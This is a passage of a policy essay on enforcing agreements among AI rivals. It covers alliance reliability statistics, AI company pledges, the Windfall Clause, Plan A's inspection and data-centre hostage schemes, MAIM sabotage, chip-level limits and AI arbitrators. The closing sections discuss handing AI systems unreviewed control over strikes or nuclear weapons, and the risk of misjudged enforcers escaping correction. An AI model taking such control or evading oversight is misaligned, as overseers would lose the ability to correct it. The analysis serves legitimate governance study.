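Now suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that one partner will stop needing the other, after which its past conduct will make no difference. Next year's cooperation then counts for only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below the 0.8 needed to sustain cooperation, so that partner cheats immediately. If both know exactly which year the need will end, cooperation can unravel from the start. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so both expect it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the year before, so both expect cheating then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

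The problem is worse when breaking the agreement might end the need for partners. Suppose it could give the cheater lasting control, worth 50 a year. With δ = 0.9, cheating is the better choice if the chance of gaining control is above about 6%. More patience helps only a little, because a patient partner also puts more value on future control. Even an endlessly patient partner would cheat if the chance were above 11%.

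### How often states honour their alliances

Alliance treaties offer some evidence of how well countries keep promises when doing so requires sacrifice. In a 2024 explainer for Good Authority, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds argued that a public treaty puts a country's reputation at stake, and that joint bases and planning increase its incentive to help if war comes.

Researchers usually measure allies' reliability by finding wars in which a treaty required a state to act and checking whether it did. Two early studies found that states complied 27% and 23% of the time, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) checked what each treaty actually required and put the rate at 74.5%. When *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in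 war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003, the rate fell to 50%. The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is about two-thirds over 200 years.

| Study | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–1944 | about 61% |
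| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1945–2003 | about 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | about 67% |

The two rates for defence pacts are inferences from Storm's figures, which are consistent with 36 of 59 promises being kept before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a promise. The early studies measured whether states joined their allies' wars, including wars the treaty didn't require them to join. The SEATO treaty, for example, committed the United States to act only against communist aggression, so it didn't require the United States to join Pakistan's war with India in 1971.

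How reliable allies appear also depends on what counts as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as fighting beside its ally only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. By that standard, the United States kept none of its alliance promises between 1945 and 2003, but only five cases tested them. Two came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, because the United States had promised to defend both countries. Another was the 1958 Taiwan crisis, in which it gave military support but did not go to war.

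The postwar sample is also unusual because wars between states tested only 19% of the alliances in force after 1945, compared with 53% of earlier ones. An alliance that deters attackers never enters the data, so weaker alliances are probably overrepresented. Chiba and colleagues attribute the low postwar rate for multilateral alliances to a small number of closely related cases. The 14% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a typical modern ally would behave, and two-thirds is a more reasonable overall estimate.

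For partners in a technology project, which states break their word matters more than how often states do so on average. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that changes in a state's power or policymaking process after it signed a treaty strongly predicted violations. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break treaties. A partner that grew much stronger by hosting the project would have at least one of these risk factors, and probably two, so the others should expect it to be less reliable than average.

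### What a broken promise costs

A state that abandons one ally doesn't necessarily lose the rest. Henry, in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, argues that other allies may even welcome the disloyalty if they feared a wider war more than being abandoned themselves. Unreliable states can still find partners. *International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios* presents evidence that governments more often bring them into multilateral alliances, which dilute the risk, than sign two-party treaties with them.

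Reputations can still fall quickly. In *Retrenchment Signaling and the Erosion of NATO Credibility under Trump 2.0*, Haynes (2026) followed opinion for a year in the United States, four allied countries and Russia. The credibility of American commitments to NATO fell sharply during the first year of President Trump's second term. Confidence in the other allies rose, but not enough to offset the loss.

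Partners who doubt an ally's promises can arm themselves. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, notes that Poland raised its military budget by 60% even though President Biden had pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. Such precautions make a bad reputation harmful, since a distrusted state gets fewer concessions. A party with a decisive lead would not need those concessions, and its former partners might have no precautions left to take.

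### What AI companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under the charter, OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, and the rival had no contract to enforce.

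This promise applies only if OpenAI is behind. If OpenAI won, the relevant promise would be a vaguer one in the same charter, to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid concentrating power unduly. The nonprofit that controls the company and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could try to enforce that promise. Their authority depends on courts and officials whom a company with a decisive lead might no longer have to obey.

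OpenAI made a more precise promise to Microsoft, a major investor. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. Earlier terms had let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI, even though OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it. The panel addressed that conflict of interest, and a court could enforce the contract in normal times. But the revenue share was due to end just as the technology became most valuable, and Microsoft would keep its access to the models only if OpenAI handed them over or someone could force it to.

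AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern safety and do not address how any gains would be divided.

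An auditor might discover that a company had broken its commitments, but punishment would be up to the government, which could withhold contracts or press for legislation as long as it remained stronger than the company. If the two gained a decisive lead together, a voluntary agreement between them would not protect other countries.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, the pledge of extremely large AI profits to good causes mentioned earlier, is a more specific promise. O'Keefe and colleagues, who set it out in 2020, noted that such profits look unlikely when a firm signs, so the pledge reduces its expected income only slightly.

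Bova and colleagues add the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Every firm gets 0 if there is a disaster, and the winner gets 1 if there isn't.

Firms cut safety because they would much rather win than lose. If the winner has to donate part of the prize, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, so firms have less reason to take risks. If the winner has to donate everything, the gap disappears and the winner chooses full safety. Firms will sign such a commitment if they value a safe world in which good causes receive the windfall more than their chances in an unrestricted race.

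The table applies the model's formulas to a pledge of the whole windfall. Firms' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each firm signs the pledge before it knows its own capability.

| Number of firms | Value to a firm of a rival's safe victory | Chance of disaster without the clause | Firms sign if the donation is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 |
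| 2 | 0 | 42% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 67% | 0.07 |

In the first row, a firm must slightly prefer the donation to a rival's victory. In the last row, where losing is as bad as disaster, it only has to slightly prefer the donation to disaster. The clause is therefore most attractive when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues propose that it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can benefit from a safer race while keeping its own profits out of the pledge. A single holdout, perhaps in another country, could therefore block it.

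The firms also have to stay in the agreement once they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues find that firms with this knowledge can often agree on a clause more easily than before, and conclude that they would have no incentive to leave in the middle of the race. That seems too optimistic for a full pledge. If the two firms in the first row each value the donation at 0.6, the leader does better without the clause whenever its head start would let it win with more than 60% safety. By the model's formulas, this happens about 72% of the time, compared with about 17% in the last row's race at the same value. A leader with a comfortable margin might accept a smaller pledge instead, unless its lead was already large enough to win with full safety, in which case it would prefer no pledge.

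Finally, the model assumes that the winner will pay. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Bova and colleagues reply that the gains from a clause give firms a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit. Firms do have that incentive before the race is won, but it doesn't guarantee that a credible way to commit exists.

### Benefits in exchange for restraint

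Governments could share the benefits of AI early instead of promising a share of some final prize. In Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposal, a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would receive benefits to compensate them for the burden. Other versions would offer rivals something in return for stopping their riskiest work, so that the leader could spend more time on safety.

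The benefits could include money, military protection, or monitored access to AI models a generation or more behind the best. The Marshall Plan is an encouraging precedent because American aid helped Western Europe recover and strengthened American alliances. But the recipients didn't have to give up a technology that might have made them dominant.

A country that gives up its own AI programme will care a great deal about whether it can lose what it gets in return. The United States could cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time, but it couldn't take back a copy of the weights. Sharing weights, or a real vote on how to use the best systems, changes the balance of power, while sharing revocable benefits leaves it mostly unchanged. A rival might therefore insist on weights or a vote, and the leader might refuse.

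Suppose a country's programme is worth 60 to it, and the United States offers 10 a year to stop. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, payments that never ended would be worth 100, well above the value of the programme. But if there is a 10% chance each year that the United States will no longer need the country's restraint and will stop paying, the payments are worth only about 53. The country should then demand at least 7 more in advance, or require the United States to deposit money with a third party, to be released to the country if the payments stop.

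The two sides could also move in reversible steps. China might halt its most advanced projects without dismantling them, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. This protects China as long as a restarted programme could still catch up. The protection weakens the longer China's halt lasts while the United States keeps advancing.

### Would a winner honour a bargain that nobody could enforce?

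Some writers on decision theory think a winner could have a reason to share even when nobody could force it to. On the usual view, a rational agent considers what its choice will cause. By the time a company has won, its rival has either slowed down or not. Sharing can't change that, so it would only leave the winner with fewer resources.

On the alternative view, an agent should choose as if it were determining what its way of making decisions recommends in every case, including those where someone else has predicted the result. If the loser slowed down because it correctly predicted that the winner would share, then the winner's generosity and the loser's restraint both depend on how the winner makes decisions. If the winner had been a company that would keep everything, its rival would have expected that, and the race would probably have been more dangerous.

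Under the proposed bargain, two AI companies both slow down. Whichever builds a superintelligence first, and keeps control of it, asks it whether the other company would have shared the future if it had won. If so, the other company gets a share, and otherwise it gets nothing. A superintelligence would be very hard to fool, so a company could qualify for a share only by actually being willing to give one.

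In the earlier 10,000-unit example, suppose that two careful companies each have an even chance of winning, while one that speeds up alone wins 80% of the time. If both speed up, they lose control of the technology. The bargain guarantees each company 5,000 units. A company that speeds up alone, intending to keep everything, has an 80% chance of 10,000 units and a 20% chance of 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth about 1,585 units, so the company prefers the bargain. But with linear utility it is worth about 8,000, so the company speeds up even if it is certain that a rival that won would detect it.

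The main objection is that the check comes too late, because the winner's superintelligence can examine the loser but neither company can examine the other while deciding whether to slow down. A company can declare that it would share whether or not it means it. Even a sincere chief executive might feel differently after winning, or might have been replaced by then. Leaders who have spent their careers among rivals trying to mislead them are also likely to distrust a clever argument for slowing down.

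A company needs a lot of confidence in its rival, though not certainty. In the logarithmic case, even if it is sure that the rival will slow down, it should do the same only if it thinks there is at least a 71% chance that the rival would share after winning. Two copies of one computer program might reasonably have that much confidence in each other, but companies with different boards, investors and governments have much weaker grounds for it.

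The companies might also disagree about which bargain to make. If both racing would mean disaster, a company may prefer to slow down alone and keep a 20% chance of winning. Its rival, knowing this, might insist on going fast, but if both companies do so, the disaster happens.

An ordinary sense of honour could also make such promises somewhat more credible, without requiring anyone to accept an unusual decision theory. People sometimes keep promises against their own interests because they would be ashamed to break them, and a leader's long record of doing so gives rivals better evidence than a declaration would. But that record would come from a world in which others could retaliate or refuse to deal with the leader again, so it would be weaker evidence of what the leader would do once they couldn't.

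## Enforcement by inspection, shared control and machines

It is hard to know in advance whether a winner will keep an agreement, but easier to check its computers. Governments could inspect each other's data centres, threaten to destroy them, build limits into the chips or let an AI system enforce the terms. Any of these methods would have to keep working while one party pulled ahead.

### Keeping every breach small

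Nuclear arms control has long relied on inspection. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors might have missed some cheating, but a hundred hidden warheads would not have let either side disarm the other. A single breach would not have been decisive under the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme either. It aimed to keep Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb, so other countries would have had time to react if Iran broke the limits.

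Inspection can reassure parties that want an agreement, but it can't ensure that they keep wanting it. Neither the Iran nuclear deal nor New START ended because inspectors found a hidden arsenal. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

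*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to apply this approach to AI. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by one of the contributors, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the most brilliant people. Those systems would spend years researching how to make superintelligence safe.

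Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

The plan estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Better chips and algorithms would gradually make small hidden projects more dangerous, so the plan aims to finish its safety work within a decade or two.

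Equal rules alone would not keep the two powers equal. As Astral Codex Ten points out, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones under international monitoring.

### The bargain over relative power

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A skips the hardest negotiation. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI, but they would disagree about who should keep the lead. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

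The United States would concede most of its lead over China in AI computing power under the deal, according to figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The American share of the world total would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%, reducing a tenfold advantage to less than twofold.

Friedman is right that inspection can't make an unacceptable division acceptable, but an acceptable one may still exist. In the earlier 10,000-unit example, a leader with logarithmic utility and an 80% chance of winning would accept about a sixth of the total, while one with linear utility would demand about four-fifths. Plan A doesn't establish which leader an American government would more closely resemble.

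Its authors are not confident either. Friedman reports that individual authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years (about 6% a year). He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse. These would require less of both governments, but might take too long if AI research speeds up as the plan's authors expect.

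### Data centres as hostages

Plan A copes better with a small hidden project than with a government that openly abandons the deal. It holds back software while the stock of chips keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder. By the plan's estimate, every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

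The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

Forethought's main worry is that nobody would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States could destroy China's in return. Fear of retaliation prevents the first strike in a nuclear standoff, but here it would discourage the strike that is supposed to enforce the agreement. China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

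The threat is more believable the more China fears a race. Suppose that racing is worth 30 to China if the technology stays under control and −100 if it doesn't, and that wrecking both sides' machines is worth 5. China should then carry out the threat only if it thinks a race has more than about a 19% chance of ending in loss of control. If American leaders believe that China's estimate is lower, the threat won't deter them.

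A third power would make enforcement harder still. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China could reach the rest, the United States would need Chinese help to stop a European breach. China and Europe could also break the agreement together, and the United States could not stop them alone, the same problem that arises when three partners rely on armies.

Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. A breakdown would then be less explosive. Governments could also move from this software-based approach to Plan A more easily than the reverse, because switching from Plan A would require them to destroy valuable machines. But better software might leak to hidden projects, and Forethought thinks it is probably safer to make AI more capable by adding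 computing power than by improving software.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a looser arrangement in 2025. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner control over them. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states would do this anyway, and that MAIM would make their behaviour more predictable.

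Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would announce which activities alarmed them most, above all AI research that no longer involves people. They would escalate their response to a violation from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. MAIM doesn't need a treaty at first, because each state's intelligence services would watch its rivals. More stable versions would add inspections.

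The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. The attack costs *I* and destroys the rival's arsenal with probability π. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π.

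With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth more than about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, but more than 910 if it has only a 10% chance. A state that can almost certainly retaliate is therefore fairly safe. The paper argues that nobody could retaliate against a state that controlled AGI, because that state would dominate its rivals in every field. If so, rivals have to act before the project succeeds, and MAIM is meant to make them able and willing to.

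Before sabotaging a rival's AI project, states would have to know how far it had got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that red lines are unclear and that states may not know who sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so the fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible.

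MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, considers the red line MAIM's biggest weakness in *Refining MAIM* (2025). AI systems help AI researchers a little more with each generation, so there may be no obvious moment to act, and full automation of AI research may come too late to serve as a warning. MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued at a slower pace.

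Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested what counts as devastating. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in most projections, fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They think MAIM would be useful even if it only provided a few years to set up proper verification.

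A delay is a strong deterrent only if it is long compared with the leader's advantage. A project with a six-month lead stays ahead after losing four months but falls behind after losing nine, unless it has delayed its rival too. Short delays might therefore restrain two closely matched states but not one with a long lead. The threat of sabotage could also weaken with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

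MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, because these are easier to see and stop. That would prevent some of the benefits of AI as well as the danger. Even then, the threat would protect only states able to carry it out. A weak partner in an AI coalition would have to hope that a stronger one acted on its behalf.

### Limits built into the chips

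Hardware could make some breaches of an agreement impossible, which would remove the need to punish them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor that would accompany each AI chip and either report what the chip was doing or restrict it. The processor might prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing what the run was for.

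If the agreement uses the processors only for verification, each state can still break its promise, and the others have to respond. If the processors enforce rules, they won't run a forbidden computation, and only an update signed by all or most of the major parties can change the rules. A state that wanted to leave would have to start producing unrestricted processors, which would give the others time to react.

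Such rules could preserve a rough balance of power by capping the size of AI models, requiring the leader to share its best ones, or letting each bloc of states veto new training runs. The leader would probably prefer to offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, a verifiable promise not to build weapons that threaten others, which would leave it otherwise free to extend its lead. A laggard has good reason to refuse, because the promise might not cover weapons nobody had yet imagined, and by the time they appeared the laggard would be too weak to demand new terms.

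All parties would need to trust the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body oversee production, with staff from each bloc present in the factories. If rival blocs could not agree on one design, each might supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors gave conflicting results.

Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. Large breaches are therefore much easier to find than small ones, so sampling suits an agreement that only has to prevent decisive breaches. It is less useful for enforcing rules that could be broken with a few chips.

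### When a leader would join

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two powers would keep such an agreement. Cooperation preserves the present balance of power, avoids the major risks and is worth 1 to each side. Winning an unrestricted race is worth *U*. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens in a race with probability *q*. If there is no catastrophe, the side that defects first wins with probability *w*. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

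*U*(1 − *q*)*w* < 1.

They suggest that *U* is at most 1.5 and *q* at least 10%. At those values, the agreement is stable if a defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Fast detection would help keep that chance near 50%, because the other side could start racing almost immediately.

A state that is already ahead has a higher chance of winning before it signs anything. Aarne and Petrie say that even a state with an 80% chance might find it worthwhile to join. This is possible, but 80% is above the limit for the values in their example. If winning is worth 1.5, joining is worthwhile for such a state only when the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. If the risk is 10%, winning has to be worth less than about 1.39.

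The table gives the leader's expected payoff from staying out when *U* is 1.5. The leader should join an equal agreement, worth 1, when that payoff is below 1.

| Leader's chance of winning | 10% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

In the last column, even a leader that is sure to beat its rival prefers to join. By the formula, this happens whenever *q* is above 1 − 1/*U*, or 33% here. (Aarne and Petrie give the cutoff as 1/*U*, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

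If an equal agreement doesn't satisfy the leader, the laggard can offer concessions. With an 80% chance of winning and a 10% risk, the leader needs 1.08 to agree, while the laggard can expect only 0.27 without a deal. If value can be transferred one for one, the laggard can give the leader 0.08 from its equal share of 1 and keep 0.92. The bargain that Friedman finds missing from Plan A may therefore exist, at least if leaders value victory no more than the model assumes.

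The leader might later want to leave the agreement. If its chance of winning rose to 95%, leaving would be worth 1.28, while the agreement would still be worth only 1.08. Hardware that prevented a sudden exit would be most useful then, because it would hold the leader to terms it no longer liked.

The model probably overstates how stable cooperation is, because it treats losing to a human rival as no better than being destroyed by AI. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would prefer to lose to a human rival. If that outcome were worth 0.5, the 74% limit would fall to 61%. As in the race models, a leader that was far ahead could also take more care, which would make leaving more attractive.

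### AI systems that keep promises

AI systems might eventually negotiate for states and firms, or police the agreements they make. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how such systems could convince each other that they will do what they say.

| Method | Why others might believe the promise | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | They can examine how the system decides | Its workings may be too complicated to understand |
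| Central arbitrator | A more powerful system, built jointly, checks each party's intentions | It would be expensive, and could still be wrong |
| Network of trust | An intermediary that both sides trust vouches for them | The right intermediary may not exist |
| Automatic device | It responds to events in a simple, fixed way | It can't handle complicated terms or surprises |
| Delegation | The party appoints an agent with its own reasons to comply | Others must believe the appointment is genuine |
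| Repeated dealings | Cheating would spoil future agreements | The last and largest stakes may be worth cheating for |

A party could bind itself with a transparent design, an automatic device or a delegate. In theory, transparency can produce cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once. Suppose that each player submits a program that can read the other's code and cooperates only if the two programs are identical. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would then defect. Two AI systems with clearly written goals might go further and merge into one system that pursued a compromise between their goals.

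Leskelä doubts this would work soon. Developers train today's AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so the systems may be as hard to read as human brains. They may also differ from each other much more than people do. Even if one system could read another's code, it might miss something the other had already started elsewhere. Delegation has a similar problem. A company can make its threats to stay in a market more believable by hiring a manager whose job is to keep it there regardless of profit, but only if rivals are sure the owners won't overrule the manager.

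If parties could not tell whether each other's promises were sincere, they might jointly build a much more capable system to judge this for them. This arbitrator would only need to report its findings, not punish anyone. Because everyone helped to build it, no party could easily bias it in secret. But greater intelligence may not be enough to make it reliable. Leskelä notes that people still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the parties did, and it might use more resources than they gained from their agreements.

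Parties might instead rely on existing trust. If A trusts B and B trusts C, B can vouch for each to the other, which would give B some power over them. Under the Myerson value, a standard rule for dividing joint gains when only some parties can communicate, B would get a third of the gains from a deal between A and C that could not happen without B.

### One laboratory for both sides

Rivals would have less to verify if they built the technology together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue for the joint laboratory described earlier, in which the two countries would share a base model and split the computing power. Each would commit to using a common system, and its staff could watch the other's work from inside the lab. If one country pulled out, the other would already have much of the same knowledge.

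Joint development at a single site would be easy to monitor but hard to govern, according to *5 Plan A scenarios*, a forum post that compares ways of organising such a deal. Physical control of the site would be very valuable, so the parties would fight over where to put it. They would also need to know that nobody was running a second project elsewhere, so a joint laboratory would need inspection as well as the voting rules and safeguards of any shared project. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the processors they describe could check for a second project.

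### Who controls the enforcer

All these arrangements eventually require one side to trust a machine that the other might have influenced. An inspector has to trust the monitoring equipment, and a state that joins a hardware agreement has to trust processors made partly by its rival. Building the equipment together helps, because each side can demand a reason for every design choice. But the party with the better engineers or the better AI may still notice something the others miss.

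A strong enforcement system also gives states a reason to try to capture it. A state whose chips escaped the common rules could refuse to approve any changes, leaving only its rivals bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might keep important states out of a ruleset agreement. If three powers had to renew the rules by majority vote, two of them could threaten to let the chips lock unless the third gave in. A basic set of permitted uses that no vote could remove would limit the damage, though Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build at first.

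The danger is greatest with an AI arbitrator. To restrain a party with a decisive strategic advantage, an enforcer would need an even greater advantage. Whoever controlled the enforcer could dominate everyone, and if nobody controlled it, the parties would depend entirely on how well they had built it. An arbitrator that only verified promises would be less dangerous, but it couldn't stop a winner from breaking them.

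Better commitment can also make threats more effective. Leskelä is somewhat reassured that most of these methods require both sides to cooperate. A party that wants a trade will help verify the other's promise, but the target of extortion has no reason to help verify a threat. The exception is simple automatic devices, which work well for threatening destruction but poorly for setting out the terms of a complicated trade.

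To remedy weak resolve under Plan A, Forethought suggests a device of roughly this kind, in which reliable AI systems would bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat much more believable, but people would lose the chance to recognise a false alarm. Leskelä mentions that unusual weather has caused near-launches of nuclear weapons. A similar mistake under Plan A could destroy most of the physical economy of both countries.

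Plan A ends with AI as the enforcer. Around 2040, once both governments are confident that their AI systems share human goals, they give those systems final say over nuclear weapons and other means of breaking the peace, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks people working with AI on this problem would probably settle on wrong answers. If they did, the governments would have given control of enforcement to systems they had misjudged, and might be unable to take it back.
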